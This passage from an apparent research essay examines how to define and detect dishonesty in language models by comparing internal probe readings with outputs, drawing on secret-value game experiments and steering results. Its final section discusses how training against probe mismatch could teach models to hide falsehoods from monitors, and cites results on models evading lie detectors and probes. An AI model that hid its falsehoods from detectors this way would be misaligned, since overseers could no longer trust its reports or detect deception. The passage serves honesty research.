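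Another fix is to count a representation as a belief only if it is stable across contexts. The belief in the chakras conversation would then be "none", much as in the benchmark when a model gives inconsistent answers. But a model that changed its internal representation whenever lying was useful would also not count as dishonest. Measured stability also depends on the probe. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts for the secret-value game. With a new probe for each prompt, the AUROC for rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With a single probe for all 14, it stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. A fixed probe isn't always better, though. One that worked on stated values fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the value, while new probes reached 1.000.

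One could also require the representation to have a causal role. But requiring it to cause the disputed reply would exclude any belief that the model overrides, including those in the clearest cases of lying by deference. In a strategic lie, a model that gives a rival the opposite of the secret value has to use that value, so the lie would change if the truth did. Dependence on the truth is therefore good evidence of a strategic lie, but a model that defers may be lying even without it.

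The probe that best decodes the truth also needn't give the direction that most affects the answer. In a version of the game where a prompt told Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals, Jayabahu steered the model along both probes' directions and measured how often it told rivals the truth when the value was 1. Steering along the ally-only probe's direction moved this rate between 0.161 and 0.929, while steering along the more accurate probe's direction moved it only between 0.365 and 0.524. Steering in the same direction on every question might just make "1" more likely, so the result doesn't establish which direction the model uses. It does mean that a causal condition and an accuracy condition can pick out different representations.

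The last repair, which requires the answer to change when the incentive is removed, comes closest to restoring the intention that the mismatch definition leaves out. The experimenter has to remove the incentive but keep the evidence. Deleting the user's remark removes both, so a return to "Canberra" shows only that the remark affected the answer. A better test keeps the remark and changes who will read the reply. Even then, an unchanged answer doesn't prove honesty, because a model trained into a habit of agreeing might still say "Sydney" when the user won't read the reply, as a habitual liar might.

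Together, the repairs suggest a definition that I find more defensible. A model is dishonest about a question if its output asserts an answer, a decoder validated in that kind of context classifies the answer as false during the same run, and the representation the decoder uses also guides other things the model does. If the model's answer changed when only the incentive changed, that would be evidence that the dishonesty was a lie in the traditional sense. None of the four cases meets all these conditions yet. The definition also loses much of the original's appeal, because one can no longer apply it by comparing a single layer with a single output.

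### Training a model not to mismatch

If developers could measure the mismatch, they might train models to avoid it. The worry is that training can remove the mismatch either by changing the output to agree with the middle layer or by changing the middle layer to agree with the output.

Suppose that training rewards agreement with the user by 1 point, as training on user ratings might do by accident, and subtracts 2 points when layer 20 and the output differ:

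| Layer 20 | Output | Reward for agreeing | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canberra | Sydney | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Sydney | Sydney | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty makes a late override score worse than telling the truth, but a model that already represents "Sydney" at layer 20 scores highest. Training would then favour replacing the override with redirected retrieval. The user would get the same false answer, but the monitor would no longer flag it. Penalising more layers could move the change to an even earlier layer, or into a form that the decoder can't read. If nothing rewarded the false answer, telling the truth would score as well as the third row, so the outcome depends as much on the rest of the training as on the penalty.

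Some evidence supports the worry. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports experiments that used a lie detector in training. Before training, the detector gave deceptive replies a probability of lying above 0.999, even when they were in casual language, a foreign language or verse. After training, models produced evasive wording and partial truths that scored much lower. The researchers conclude that such training is safest with an accurate detector and strong pressure to stay close to an honest reference model. These results concern how the models word their replies, so they don't show a falsehood moving between layers. Jayabahu also cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade probes that examine one token at a time, while probes that combine information from many tokens still worked.

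Training a model to lie may also change what it believes. According to Al Zami and colleagues, Cooney and colleagues found that models trained to lie often didn't believe the claims they were denying. A false answer from such a model is closer to an error than to a lie.

Other results are more encouraging. In the secret-value game, the true value remained readable at every layer from the fourth to the last, even after training that rewarded deceiving rivals. However, that training didn't penalise mismatch, and the value was in the prompt. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that training Llama-2 models to bring their internal vectors closer to those produced by honest instructions raised honesty on the benchmark by 6.6 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 points in the 13-billion one. Training on internal states can therefore improve what a model says, and doesn't have to result in better-hidden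 dishonesty.

None of these studies measured whether a falsehood appeared at an earlier layer after training against mismatch. To find out, one could train a model with the penalty at layer 20 and compare it with a copy trained the same way without the penalty. Layer-by-layer patching would show where the user's remark takes effect in each model. If the penalised model still answered "Sydney" and the remark took effect several layers earlier than in the copy, the training would have moved the falsehood to an earlier layer without changing the answer.
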